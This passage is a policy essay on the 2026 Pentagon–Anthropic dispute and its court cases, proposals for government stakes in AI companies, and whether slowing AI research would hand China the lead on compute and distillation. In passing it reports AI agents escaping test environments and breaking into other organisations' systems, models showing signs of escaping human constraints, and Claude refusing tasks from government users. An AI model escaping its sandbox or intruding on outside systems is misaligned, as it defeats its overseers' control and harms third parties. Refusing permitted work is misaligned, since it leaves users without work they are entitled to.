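Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, explained the change in a blog post with his colleague James Manyika. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should win it, and that companies and like-minded governments should work together on national security. Page had given up his job at Alphabet in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held a majority of the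 votes, so they could presumably have influenced the decision.

Alarm had led Google to give up weapons work, but it returned without an order from the military. Its executives cited competition, and fear of falling behind was part of the reason. There was also money in it. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each.

### What Anthropic would and wouldn't sell

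Anthropic willingly supplied AI to the American government. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

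In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned the request into a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he called for an "AI-first" military and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He titled one section "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, as accelerationists had argued for years. But the memorandum dealt only with purchasing, where a customer may insist on its own terms and a company can refuse the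 contract.

Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI. The government can lawfully gather many scraps of information about a person, and AI can put them all together, which nobody had the time to do before. On weapons, he doubted that Claude was reliable enough, so Anthropic could still agree later. Limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses offered little protection on either point. No American law banned autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own policy required only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

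The Pentagon had a reasonable case too. Contract terms that look clear in an office can become arguable during an operation, and the Pentagon would then be arguing with a software company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions if officials called them for permission in real time. Anthropic may have thought this was flexible, but an officer under fire probably wouldn't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that embeds itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

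### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said nothing about its models being unsafe. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

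The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could also use it to make a company rewrite its terms or retrain a model. If Hegseth had tried this with Anthropic and won, the company would have stayed private, but the Pentagon would have decided what its product was for. That would have been closer to a military takeover of AI than anyone has come.

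AI-risk advocates have a slightly awkward history with this law. In October 2023 President Biden, alarmed about AI, invoked it to make companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Critics complained that he was stretching a wartime measure. But Hegseth hardly needed the precedent, because the act was meant to make companies supply the military. He was also threatening to take the product, while Biden had required only information.

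Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so it could have threatened Anthropic's survival.

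OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Sam Altman said the deal respected similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, and the limits relied largely on existing law and policy. After complaints, OpenAI added firmer language on surveillance.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here". That is an odd message to send to a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat to national security. It seems much more likely that he was using a threat to negotiate better terms.

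### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which send disputes to different courts. Anthropic therefore sued twice on the same day, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Procurement law of 2010, covering national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
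| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Practical result | Agencies may not enforce Trump's ban or Hegseth's boycott | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, the Pentagon justified its action with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned this argument. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company. Lin thought that Hegseth and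 Trump had wanted to make an example of a critic. Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to destroy the company's business with everyone else.

Judge Gregory Katsas made a better argument for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one that concerned Claude's training more than secret access. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. A dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Such failures could happen whatever the motives of the people who trained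 the model.

The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The quarrel over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

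The courts differed partly in how much benefit of the doubt they gave the military. The United States was at war with Iran in April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. The court weighed the war against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic itself estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if every measure took effect.

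Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think Congress had meant to treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more natural. The 2018 act lists sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data, and then covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. A supplier that puts its limits in the contract is very different from a spy who hides a flaw in a chip. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

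Under the majority's reading, openly stated restrictions can count as manipulation, so any software company that limits how customers use its product also has reason to worry. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors. If the government can take this action against one supplier, others may comply without facing it themselves.

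### Did Anthropic's warnings provoke the Pentagon?

The two courts disagreed about motive, the part of the case most relevant to Page's prediction. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons.

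Lin also pointed to the timing. The contractual limits were about as old as the Pentagon's use of Claude, but nobody there had called them a security risk until newspapers reported the dispute. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both judges have their dates right, but the dates can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both.

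OpenAI's deal is better evidence. If its contract really protected the same two limits, the Pentagon can't have objected to them very much, and Lin's explanation looks stronger. Amodei didn't believe it did, and in a leaked memo to his staff he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had conceded what Anthropic wouldn't, and the Pentagon rewarded one company and punished the other for the reason Katsas gives. Amodei's criticism of OpenAI's contract therefore helps the government's case about motive. He also told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. That could also be true, since officials can dislike a company for several reasons.

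According to Judge Katsas, a refusal to supply set off the designation, while Judge Lin attributed it to public criticism of the government. Neither concluded, as Page's theory requires, that Hegseth had listened to Amodei's warnings, decided that AI was as dangerous as an atomic bomb, and moved to take it away from him. Ben Thompson's argument that a state would have to do so may still describe the future, but it fits badly with Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors to choose from.

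Accelerationists could defend a longer version of the theory, in which Anthropic refused because it was alarmed about what AI might do, and its refusal provoked the military's threats. That is probably true. But a company without those worries would have avoided the fight by giving the Pentagon what it wanted, the same models with no limits, and the military would have ended up with more control over AI.

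At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The concern that AI is hard to control doesn't seem to have made the military any warier of other companies' AI, although their models are black boxes too.

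The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but it won only the right not to use it. Other parts of the government stayed away for only a few weeks. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

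### Would owning the companies mean controlling them?

A government can own part of a company without controlling it, or have a great deal of control while owning almost nothing. The Trump administration had done both before anyone seriously discussed shares in AI companies. In August 2025 the government took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In June 2025, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, it had obtained a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The Pentagon also became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American mining company, to get a supply of rare-earth magnets that didn't depend on China.

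Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each large AI company drew on fears about jobs and was meant to give the public control. If the government's shares carried ordinary votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

The federal stakes Trump was discussing in June were a milder idea, closer to the Intel deal than to the golden share. Altman had reportedly suggested shareholdings before Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic, so neither alarm nor the military seems to have prompted the talks. An AI company might want the government as a shareholder for commercial reasons, since the government would then have a motive to help it with permits, contracts and loans.

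Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the American security state, has called for outright nationalisation. Many people on the left see public ownership as a way to restrain powerful companies. But nationalising an AI company could make it harder to restrain the military, because the president commands the armed forces and would probably appoint the company's head. In February 2026 Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and then take him to court, whereas the head of a government laboratory who refused him would lose the job unless Congress had written unusually strong protections into the law.

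Government ownership would therefore make a military takeover easier, even if nobody intended one. So far, a senator, a president, a journalist and at least one chief executive have called for ownership, but generals have not. The Pentagon has shown much more interest in contract terms than in ownership.

### An accord and a new command

In the last week of September 2026, the government took a further step towards overseeing AI companies and another towards using more AI in war.

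On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government has thus enlisted Anthropic as a partner in AI safety while the Pentagon continues to defend designating the company a supply-chain risk.

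Of the events in this record, the accord is the one most plausibly caused by alarm, since officials had taken little interest in safety until Mythos frightened them. It provides for outside audits, but its commitments don't require anyone to sell to the military or give the government a say in who runs the companies. How voluntary the commitments are is open to doubt, given what had happened to a company that refused Hegseth, but outside audits are far from what Page feared.

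Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command the next day, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to unify and improve the military's drone operations. The command will work on autonomous and robotic systems across all the services and should start late in 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials issued the memo, with deadlines for setting up the command, two months after the speech.

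Despite its name, the new command will control the military's own machines, not the companies that make AI. Armies want drones because they are cheap, work well and keep soldiers out of danger, and would want them even if nobody had written about superintelligence. The command could still lead to more disputes like the one with Anthropic. During the Iran war, the military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported. A command devoted to autonomous warfare will have reasons to let machines make some of those decisions, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. It would then want to buy one of the two things that Anthropic refused to sell.

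## Would slowing down give China the lead?

Google's executives cited global competition when they dropped their pledge not to build AI for weapons, and competition with China is now the usual reason for refusing to slow AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that America would lose its edge to China if there were a moratorium on AI development, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei had already told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down too.

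### A lead that nobody can win back

Marc Andreessen ended *Why AI Will Save the World* with China, which he considered the greatest AI risk. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and wants to spread that use abroad, so American companies should build as fast as they can. That is his reason for wanting America to win, but it doesn't explain why a country that slowed down couldn't speed up again later.

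In *The AI danger that matters most?*, *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) explains why a lost lead in AI could be permanent, using an argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI helps to build the next AI. A country that falls behind has worse tools for catching up, so it could end up "losing a lead that is never recoverable". Brose wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible, but adds that "we cannot slow down".

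Brose's company sells autonomous weapons, which makes him a bootlegger by Andreessen's test. His argument still deserves an answer because it holds even for people who think AI is dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% might prefer that Americans take that risk if China would otherwise take it slightly later. President Trump expressed a similar view in a post that week, and Leavy (2026) thought the president's instincts were right in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

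The argument holds only if four things are true: the American lead is short enough to lose during a slowdown; China keeps going while America holds back; a lead reinforces itself, so that whoever falls behind stays behind; and having the better model gives a country military power over its rivals.

### How long is the lead?

As far as outsiders can tell, American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, puts the lead at six to nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts it at a few months. Qi instead cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap in overall performance between the top American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%. Nobody can convert a percentage of a test score into months of work, though,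 and the last few points on a test may be the hardest to get.

Public tests also leave out models that each side keeps private. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models outsiders can't use, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

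So America's lead is probably short enough to lose by slowing down. The reason it is so short matters just as much, because some of China's progress may depend on America's.

### How much do Chinese companies copy?

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which is much cheaper than working everything out from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that rivals don't need to break into the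 Pentagon's systems if they can copy the public models those systems depend on.

It is unclear how much difference distillation makes. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a motive, since American officials would rather attribute China's progress to copying than to its engineers, who want the credit themselves. The engineers certainly deserve some of it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies, short of chips and capital, have found algorithms and engineering techniques that get more out of their hardware.

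The race argument is weaker if Chinese companies owe most of their progress to distilling American models, because they couldn't continue at the same speed once American progress slowed. An official who attributes nearly all of China's success to distillation is therefore, presumably without meaning to, giving Americans a reason to think they could slow down without losing the lead.

Copying also weakens the case for sprinting. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, whether by distilling models, copying research secrets or stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that sprints without securing its work also helps its rival advance. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security. That would help only if they used the time that way, and they could also tighten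 security without slowing down.

### Who has the chips?

The American advantage in compute, the capacity available to train and run AI models, is the main reason to doubt that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research.

The Forethought analysis assumes that a slower pace would be good for safety, and covers only whether America can slow down without giving China the lead. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately keeping research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use the AI they already have. A pause would temporarily stop the development of stronger models.

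Parrack argues that a company with more compute can do AI research faster, because it can run more experiments and more of the AI systems that now do part of the research. Speed increases less than proportionally with compute, because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so as a rule of thumb, four times the compute gives twice the speed. If the American company used only as much compute for research as its rival, it could keep up and have more than two-thirds of its own compute left for safety, security or anything else.

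Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. Suppose China has one unit of compute to America's nine and spends half a unit on research, leaving half a unit for other uses. America could match that research effort and have 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much. This slightly overstates America's advantage, because several American companies compete with one another. If four of them each matched China's research effort, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

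Parrack (2026) calls the analysis in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* preliminary, and credits earlier versions of the argument to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. One part of the argument is weak. Parrack suggests that pacing may not slow progress at all, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months through haste, in failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and its AI agents have escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. These are good reasons for OpenAI to take more care, but they don't show that a company with a cap on its compute would get as far as it would by being more careful without one.

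The compute gap itself looks real. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on four buildings. Cooling capacity shows roughly how much heat a building produces and therefore how much power its computers use, which they estimated at 286 megawatts. They then used records of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the three buildings already running had computing power equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard measure.

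The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 would be far larger even if their estimate were well off. They looked for bigger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

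China won't soon make up the difference with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei will produce about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's best. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. David Feith testified in June 2026 that compute would probably decide the contest and that China's chips were falling further behind.

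Other estimates make China look much stronger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than a thousand Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. They also note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But their figures cover data centres of every kind, and one full of ordinary servers or weaker chips can use a lot of power without doing much AI computing.

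| Comparison | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute | about 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| All AI compute | about 7 to 1 | Hoover Institution |
| AI compute made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Largest American site against Horinger | about 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Data-centre power for all uses | about 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |

Ben Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the AI race misjudge what Beijing can do. It compares their fear to the imaginary missile gap, which Haydn Belfield also used as a warning. The comparison fits compute well, since America's actual advantage in missiles was about ten to one, close to Parrack's ratio for compute. It fits models less well, because Chinese models are only months behind and satellite photographs can't show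 a model's capabilities.

### Could China get round the shortage?

National totals of compute can mislead, because a country needs only one company at the frontier. When the largest training runs used about 100,000 chips, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that China could match that scale if it gathered enough chips in one place. Parrack considers the same objection and notes that if three Chinese companies of equal size pooled their compute, most of a single American company's 3.5-fold advantage would disappear.

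Pooling chips becomes less effective, however, as leading models need more of them. CSIS itself expects that training one leading model will take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. By Cottier and Bye's figures, those chips combined would provide only about 60% of Colossus 2's compute, and Huawei's customers are using them for other things.

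Renting is a more serious loophole. Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that relies on the *South China Morning Post*, puts their remote access at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about a dozen times Horinger's computing capacity. Counting cooling towers in Inner Mongolia would miss all of this capacity because it is abroad.

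Smuggling adds to this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because they have been poorly enforced. They have evidently had some effect, since Wang describes Chinese companies as severely short of compute and scrambling to rent or smuggle it. But he also thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it solved the shortage. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as America, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how this extra power could help it narrow the gap.

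Anyone who wants to stay ahead of China therefore has a better reason to worry about chips than about safety tests. A test that delays a model by a month shortens a lead of six to nine months by at most one month. If America sold China its best chips, it could remove the main obstacle to Chinese progress for years. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in two scenarios for 2028. In one, America protects its compute advantage by tightening export controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, China catches up through the loopholes. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

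### What happens at half speed?

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, meaning that the Chinese company would need six months at full speed to get to where the American one is today. Suppose also that they have equal compute and that neither copies the other. If the American company drops to half speed, it gets through half a month's work each month while its rival gets through a whole month's. The gap closes by half a month every month, so they draw level after a year. In general,

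months until level = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)

which here is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12. This is the race argument in its simplest form, and on these assumptions it's right. A nine-month lead would last only 18 months.

Now suppose that half the rival's speed comes from its own research and half from copying, and that it has less to copy as it gets closer. Each month it does half a month's work of its own and copies a twelfth of the remaining gap. When the gap is six months, copying also adds half a month's work, so the rival matches a leader at full speed and stays six months behind. If the leader drops to half speed, the rival's own research matches the leader's pace, and copying narrows the gap. After *t* months the gap is 6 × e^(−*t*/12) months, which is 2.2 months after one year and 0.8 after two. The rival gains more slowly as the gap shrinks, so it never quite catches up, and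 copying cannot put it ahead.

Compute also affects how long the lead lasts. If the American company's chips make its research 1.9 times as fast as its rival's, then slowing to half speed still leaves it working at 0.95 times the rival's speed. The gap closes by only a twentieth of a month each month, so the lead lasts ten years.

| Situation | Leader at half speed | Leader stops completely |
|---|---|---|
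| Equal compute, no copying | level after 12 months | 6 months |
| Rival owes half its speed to copying | never quite level | about 8 months |
| Compute makes the leader 1.5 times as fast | 2 years | 6 months |
| Compute makes the leader 1.9 times as fast | 10 years | 6 months |

More compute speeds up a company that is still developing AI, but it doesn't help one that has stopped. Johnson's warning about a moratorium is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against the slower rate of progress Amodei proposed. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that America can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't, and that seems right for rules that delay companies by a few weeks or slow them modestly.

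The ten-year figure is very sensitive to the estimated speed advantage, though. If compute made the American company 1.8 times as fast instead of 1.9, the lead would last five years. An advantage that large also doesn't match what has happened so far. A company that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival would extend a six-month lead to almost 17 months within a year, and American companies haven't done that. Either extra compute doesn't yet speed up research that much, or Chinese companies make up most of the difference by copying. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, which is plausible, but it makes the 1.9 closer to a forecast than a measurement.

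### Would China keep going?

Almost nobody expects China to slow down just because America does. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think neither country is ready to slow down, though the two governments have plenty to discuss. Even writers who favour pacing want something in return. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), says America needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

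Chinese commentators often regard the American debate as a trick. Qi's article appeared in *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main daily, and the experts it quotes see no real difference between Amodei and Johnson, saying both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved, and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained more mildly of fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

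*Global Times* is not a neutral source on American motives, but its suspicion has some basis. Amodei's letter also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. To Beijing, a plan in which America slows down slightly while trying to slow China much more must look very much like containment.

Two months later, by contrast, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

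The essay counts against the idea that nobody in Beijing cares about losing control of AI. American advocates of the race argument tend to picture a rival whose only fear is losing, and their Chinese counterparts picture America in much the same way. But the essay isn't a policy, and a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer to build it first, as several American executives do.

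China's armed forces have a more specific reason to keep developing AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. A country that relies on hidden missiles to deter an attack can't easily relax while its rival gets better at finding them. If America slowed its research but kept using AI for targeting, China would have little reason to feel safer.

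The race argument is right that China would probably keep developing advanced AI if others slowed down. Its speed would then matter most, and for now the shortage of chips limits that speed more than any decision in Beijing does.

### Can a lead become permanent?

Brose's claim that AI speeds up AI research is well supported. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research "has empirical support". The think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that advantages in compute would probably create a "self-reinforcing cycle" that made it increasingly hard for other countries to close the gap.

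But AI's ability to improve itself isn't enough to make a lead permanent. If two companies had equally good staff and equal compute, and each used its latest model to build the next, the one that started six months later would go through the same stages at the same accelerating rate. The difference in capability between their models might become enormous, but the delay would stay at six months unless the leader slowed down. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower from competing, or have some other advantage, such as more compute.

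Because America has more compute, CNAS's cycle is a reason to expect the American lead to grow, which makes an American slowdown less dangerous than Brose suggests. If China got six months ahead and America then returned to full speed, doing research 1.9 times as fast would let America catch up in less than seven months. That estimate is too optimistic, because Parrack's 1.9 assumes that both countries have equally good models, and China's would by then be better. Brose could still be right if having a slightly better model speeds up research more than having several times the compute does, but he doesn't give evidence that it would.

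Another difficulty with his scenario is that AI-risk advocates most fear losing control of AI that builds its own successors, each generation faster than the last. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, allies and money. A lead that compounds faster makes winning the race depend more on alignment and leaves everyone less time to get alignment right.

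### Do better models make stronger armies?

A better model gives a country no military advantage until its armed forces can use it. The Cipher Brief calls a small lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. They have to buy equipment, write doctrine, train soldiers and find out what breaks. By the time an army had learned to use a model, its rival might have had an equally good one for years. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races between America and China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. They say that reaching the frontier first isn't enough to win.

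Cyberwarfare is one exception, because a model like Mythos is useful almost as soon as it exists. A country that had one six months before its rival could do a lot of damage, or fix many of its own weaknesses, before the rival caught up. The Chinese studies suggest another exception, since software that finds hidden missile launchers might work with satellites and weapons that a military already has. Those studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but they don't establish what American AI can do, and military researchers everywhere have reasons to take a rival's technology seriously when they apply for funding. Even if the fear is unfounded, it could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

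The number of AI models matters in both cases, as well as their quality. Parrack argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This is reassuring about ordinary attacks, though an attacker needs to find only one way into any of the systems a defender has to protect. Having more models would not help against a weapon that worked the first time.

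### When the race argument would be right

The race argument would become much stronger if America lost its advantage in compute. That could happen if it sold China its best chips, if Chinese companies kept renting more of them abroad, or if Huawei found a way round the export controls years earlier than Somala and Bye expect. A badly designed slowdown might also contribute. If a cap on research left American data centres with spare chips, their owners would look to rent them out, and Chinese companies would be eager customers. With equal compute and neither side copying the other, slowing America to half speed would use up a six-month lead in a year.

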